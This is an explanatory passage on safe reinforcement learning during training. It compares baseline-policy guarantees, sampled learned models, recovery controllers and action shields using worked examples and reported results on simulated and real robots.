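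Tomashevskiy tested the method with ten seeds on a simulated car merging into traffic, where the density, speed and aggressiveness of the other cars could change. The method reduced violations mainly shortly after a change. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each set of conditions lasted only two steps on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence about safety immediately after a change than about longer-term recovery.

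A deadline can also apply to ordinary training. With a deadline of five epochs, all 45 of run C's violations would pass, while run D's single violation and run B's early burst would fail. A violation still in progress when training stops would also fail if it had already lasted more than five epochs. The right deadline depends on the equipment. In the maintenance example, where the robot breaks down at 1,000 units of wear, an agent at a cost of 40 has six epochs to recover, but one at a cost of 200 would break the robot in the first epoch.

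## How far violations during training can be avoided

A cost curve is hard to judge without knowing how low it could have been. Run B has a cost of 200 for its first 20 epochs, while run A never exceeds the limit. The algorithm behind run A may be better, or its designer may have given the agent a safe policy before training began.

### Why an agent that starts from nothing meets danger

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, one of which injures someone. If the agent knows nothing about the buttons, it will press the wrong one half the time, and no algorithm can do better. Vignola and colleagues point out that, for exploration in general, nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

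A single injury might be enough to teach an agent that remembered it, but, as Ray and colleagues pointed out, an agent that learns only from its latest batch of experience has to keep encountering hazards. Once its policy avoids hazards, new batches contain few collisions, and the policy can drift back towards the hazards.

The argument assumes that the agent begins with no knowledge, has no safe policy to start from, needs a new real event for each thing it learns, and always carries out the actions it chooses. Each of the usual remedies removes one of these assumptions, often by moving some of the cost outside what the curve measures.

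| Remedy | Assumption it removes | What the curve may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prior data | The agent starts out ignorant | Unsafe events during data collection |
| Known safe policy | The agent has no safe way to begin | The work of finding and testing that policy |
| Learned model | Every lesson needs a new real event | Real events used to build the model |
| Backup controller | The agent always carries out its own choices | Unsafe events while the controller was learning |

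A fair standard for a cost curve is the lowest cost that an agent with the same prior knowledge and help could have achieved.

### A known safe policy and cautious estimates

An agent can learn without ever running a policy that breaks the limit if it has a safe policy to start from. Researchers first proved this for problems with few states, using linear programmes that grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to larger problems, provided that a known list of features exactly describes the rewards, costs and transitions. Its algorithm's computing time does not depend on the number of states.

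The designer supplies a safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a margin $\xi$. The agent estimates rewards optimistically to encourage itself to try unfamiliar actions. It estimates costs cautiously, adding an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as it collects data, and considers only policies whose cautious cost estimate is within the limit. Early in training there may be no such policy, because even the safe policy's estimate may be too high. The agent then uses the safe policy, which also gives it more data.

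For example, suppose a delivery robot has two routes and a cost limit of 25. The slow route has an average cost of 15 and a reward of 10, and the fast route has an average cost of 40 and a reward of 20. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route on 40% of trips, for an expected reward of 14. The robot's designer doesn't give it any of these averages, but does specify that the slow route is safe by a margin of 10.

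To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the robot's estimates are accurate and that its allowance after $n$ trips on a route is $50/\sqrt{n+1}$. Before its first trip on the fast route, it assumes a cost of 100, the worst possible. If $p$ is the share of trips on the fast route, the robot needs

$$(1-p)\,\hat{c}_{\text{slow}} + p\,\hat{c}_{\text{fast}} \le 25,$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the cautious cost of each route.

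| Stage | Cautious cost, slow / fast | Trips on fast route | True expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 99 trips | Above 20 / 100 | 0% | 15 | 10 |
| Trip 100 | 20 / 100 | 6% | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| After 899 slow and 99 fast trips | 16.7 / 45 | 29% | 22.4 | 12.9 |
| In the long run | 15 / 40 | 40% | 25 | 14 |

In the version of the algorithm for single decisions like this one, the agent falls back whenever its allowance for the safe policy exceeds half the margin. The margin here is 10, so the agent falls back until the allowance drops to 5, which takes 99 trips. With a margin of 5, it would take 399. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of fallbacks grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so fallbacks become a negligible share of a long run.

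Avoiding violations this way slows learning. The robot gives up 4 units of reward on each of its first 99 trips, and smaller amounts for a long time afterwards. In the general theorem, the bound on total lost reward still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it would without a constraint. But the safety requirement multiplies the main term by about $mH^2/\xi$, where $m$ is the number of features, $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\xi$ is the margin. With five features, four steps and a margin of 1, that factor is 80. With 1,000 steps, it would be five million. These are upper bounds, and nobody yet knows whether a better algorithm could avoid dividing by the margin in this term.

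In small simulations, the largest of which had 100 states and four-step episodes, the algorithm never broke the constraint over ten seeds. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem kept breaking it. The fallbacks stopped after about 10,000 episodes. However, Kitamura and colleagues chose fairly small uncertainty allowances by hand, so the experiments don't show that the theorem's settings would be practical.

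### Bad episodes under a zero-violation guarantee

The theorem limits the expected cost of each policy, which is the every-policy reading of the constraint, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. The delivery robot ends up taking the fast route on 40% of its trips, and each of those trips has a cost of 40, yet its record contains no violations.

In PointGoal1, a robot that stands still outside the hazards has a cost of 0, and no 1,000-step episode can cost more than 1,000. The robot could therefore stand still in 97.5% of episodes and explore recklessly in the other 2.5%, and its expected cost would never exceed 25. Run B had 200 episodes at a cost of 200 before it became safe. If those episodes were spread over 8,000 in this way, the robot would stay within the limit, but it would still spend 40,000 steps in hazards, and learning would take 40 times as long.

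The guarantee also holds only "with high probability", and only if the designer's information is correct. Suppose the designer measured the slow route on a dry floor, but the floor is wet during training and the route's cost is 30. All 99 fallback trips would then break the limit. If the features leave out something that affects cost, the allowances may also be too small, no matter how much data the robot collects.

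### Testing policies in several learned models

A robot with a model of its environment can test a policy in the model before using it. CAP (2021), short for conservative and adaptive penalty, raised the predicted cost wherever the model's predictions were uncertain and used observed costs to adjust the size of the increase. ActSafe (2024) explored cautiously for several episodes before pursuing reward. The theoretical version of ActSafe must check each policy against the worst plausible model. Vignola and colleagues note that this is usually too hard to compute, so practical versions use shortcuts that the original guarantees don't cover.

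The method described earlier requires a policy to meet the limit in every model in a sampled set. If the set is large enough, at least one model is probably close to reality. The agent doesn't need to know which one, as long as the limit it applies in the models is slightly stricter than the actual limit.

The number of models needed can be very large. Suppose a random model has a 1 in 20 chance of being close enough on any one state variable. A system with two variables then needs about 1,200 models for 95% confidence that at least one is close enough on every variable, and a system with four needs about 480,000. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their simulations.

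Those simulations involved swinging up a pendulum, either on its own or attached to a cart. Over five seeds, the method met the limit in every episode, while a version that checked policies only against the average model broke it on both tasks. The method also requires each policy to visit enough unfamiliar situations, unless the highest-reward policy already does so. On the pendulum task, it learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent three or five episodes on exploration alone. These runs sampled models in a quicker way that the safety theorem does not cover.

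The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind some tyres. Cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. Before it began learning online, the car drove for about seven minutes under a safe but mediocre policy, which produced 25,000 transitions at 60 control steps per second. Over the next 75 episodes, averaged over three seeds, the car stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the earlier policy. A version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs.

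Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks as the models for the car, and they say the theorems do not apply to this version. The test is still good evidence that a few minutes of safe driving data can make further learning on a real machine much less dangerous. Their additional simulated benchmarks are less clear evidence, because the data came from a policy that may have been unsafe, and the cost curves begin only after that data was collected.

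### Counting the falls behind a recovery controller

The reductions in falls reported earlier for SafeExplorer assume that its recovery controller already exists. Daneshmand and colleagues also counted the falls that occurred while they were training it, and including them changes the comparison considerably:

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the controller | Reduction, excluding / including controller training |
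|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255× / 21× |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43× / 2.0× |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21× / 2.8× |

The right comparison depends on how often a developer will reuse the controller. If one controller served ten training runs on Ant, each run would account for about 1,800 of the controller's falls, and the reduction would be about 14-fold. The remaining falls would also matter on a physical robot, because the Go1 runs correspond to about 44 hours of robot time, and 830 falls in that time would mean about one every three minutes.

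A recovery controller does not guarantee fewer falls. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier recovery methods to use the same controller, and both had more than 50,000 falls on Ant, more than PPO had with no controller. When the controller acted, those methods still updated the policy as if its own proposed action had produced the result. SafeExplorer leaves the controller's actions out of the main policy update and separately trains the policy to imitate successful recoveries. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, controllers that were too weak led to about three times as many falls as PPO.

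### Checking each action with a shield

A shield checks an action before the agent takes it. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns one policy for the task and a backup policy for avoiding danger. For each action that the task policy suggests, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy. If the probability is above a threshold, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

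The designer sets the thresholds so that the total risk in an episode is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an agent could have about 500 unsafe episodes in 10,000 and still meet the requirement.

This protection is guaranteed from the first episode if the designer knows the exact probability of each transition and the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. If the agent has to estimate those probabilities, the theorem requires it to try every action in every state many times. With 100 states, a ten-step lookahead and an error tolerance of 0.01, that means on the order of 100 million tries of each action in each state, before a logarithmic factor. These include the dangerous actions, so the guarantee can't cover an agent while it collects all of this data itself. A third version estimates the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee applies only once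 those estimates have converged.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on small tasks with ten seeds, and it met the required safety probability in almost all of them. However, their main comparison is another final average. It covers only the last 100 training episodes, so it gives little information about how safe the agent was while its risk estimates were still poor.

### Safety without learning

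These methods, too, need to be measured on return as well as safety, because an agent can stay safe by doing very little. On a small media-streaming task in the same study, a method that suppresses risky actions had a safety probability of 1.000 but a return of −40, the worst of the nine methods compared. The shielded agent that estimated risk without a model had a safety probability of 0.961, just above the required 0.96, and a return of about −22.

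Results on Safety Gym show a less extreme version of this tradeoff. Goodall and Belardinelli added their shield to DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model from camera images, and compared it with the unshielded version over five seeds:

| Task | Return, unshielded / shielded | Violation rate, unshielded / shielded |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 / 17.3 | 0.056 / 0.005 |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 / 7.9 | 0.188 / 0.021 |
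| CarGoal1 | 17.4 / 7.6 | 0.084 / 0.004 |

The shield cut the violation rate by about 90% or more on every task. It also reduced the return by 22% on PointGoal1, which may well be an acceptable trade, and by more than half on the other two tasks. Some of the drop in violations on those two tasks may come from the agent reaching fewer goals and so passing fewer hazards.

One way to measure both safety and learning is to count the unsafe events that occur before an agent becomes good enough at its task. Daneshmand and colleagues count falls until the smoothed reward crosses a threshold and stays above it for a set period, and they separately report how many seeds never meet this criterion. On Ant, CPO had about as many falls as SafeExplorer over the whole of training (838 and 866, respectively), but its final reward was less than half as high. SafeExplorer reached the main reward threshold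 on all ten seeds, and CPO on none.

The ranking can change with the reward threshold. At the lowest threshold on HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on all ten seeds, typically with one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded on nine, typically with about eight. A developer who needs only a slow, steady gait might therefore do better with PPO-Lagrangian, which also needs no recovery controller.
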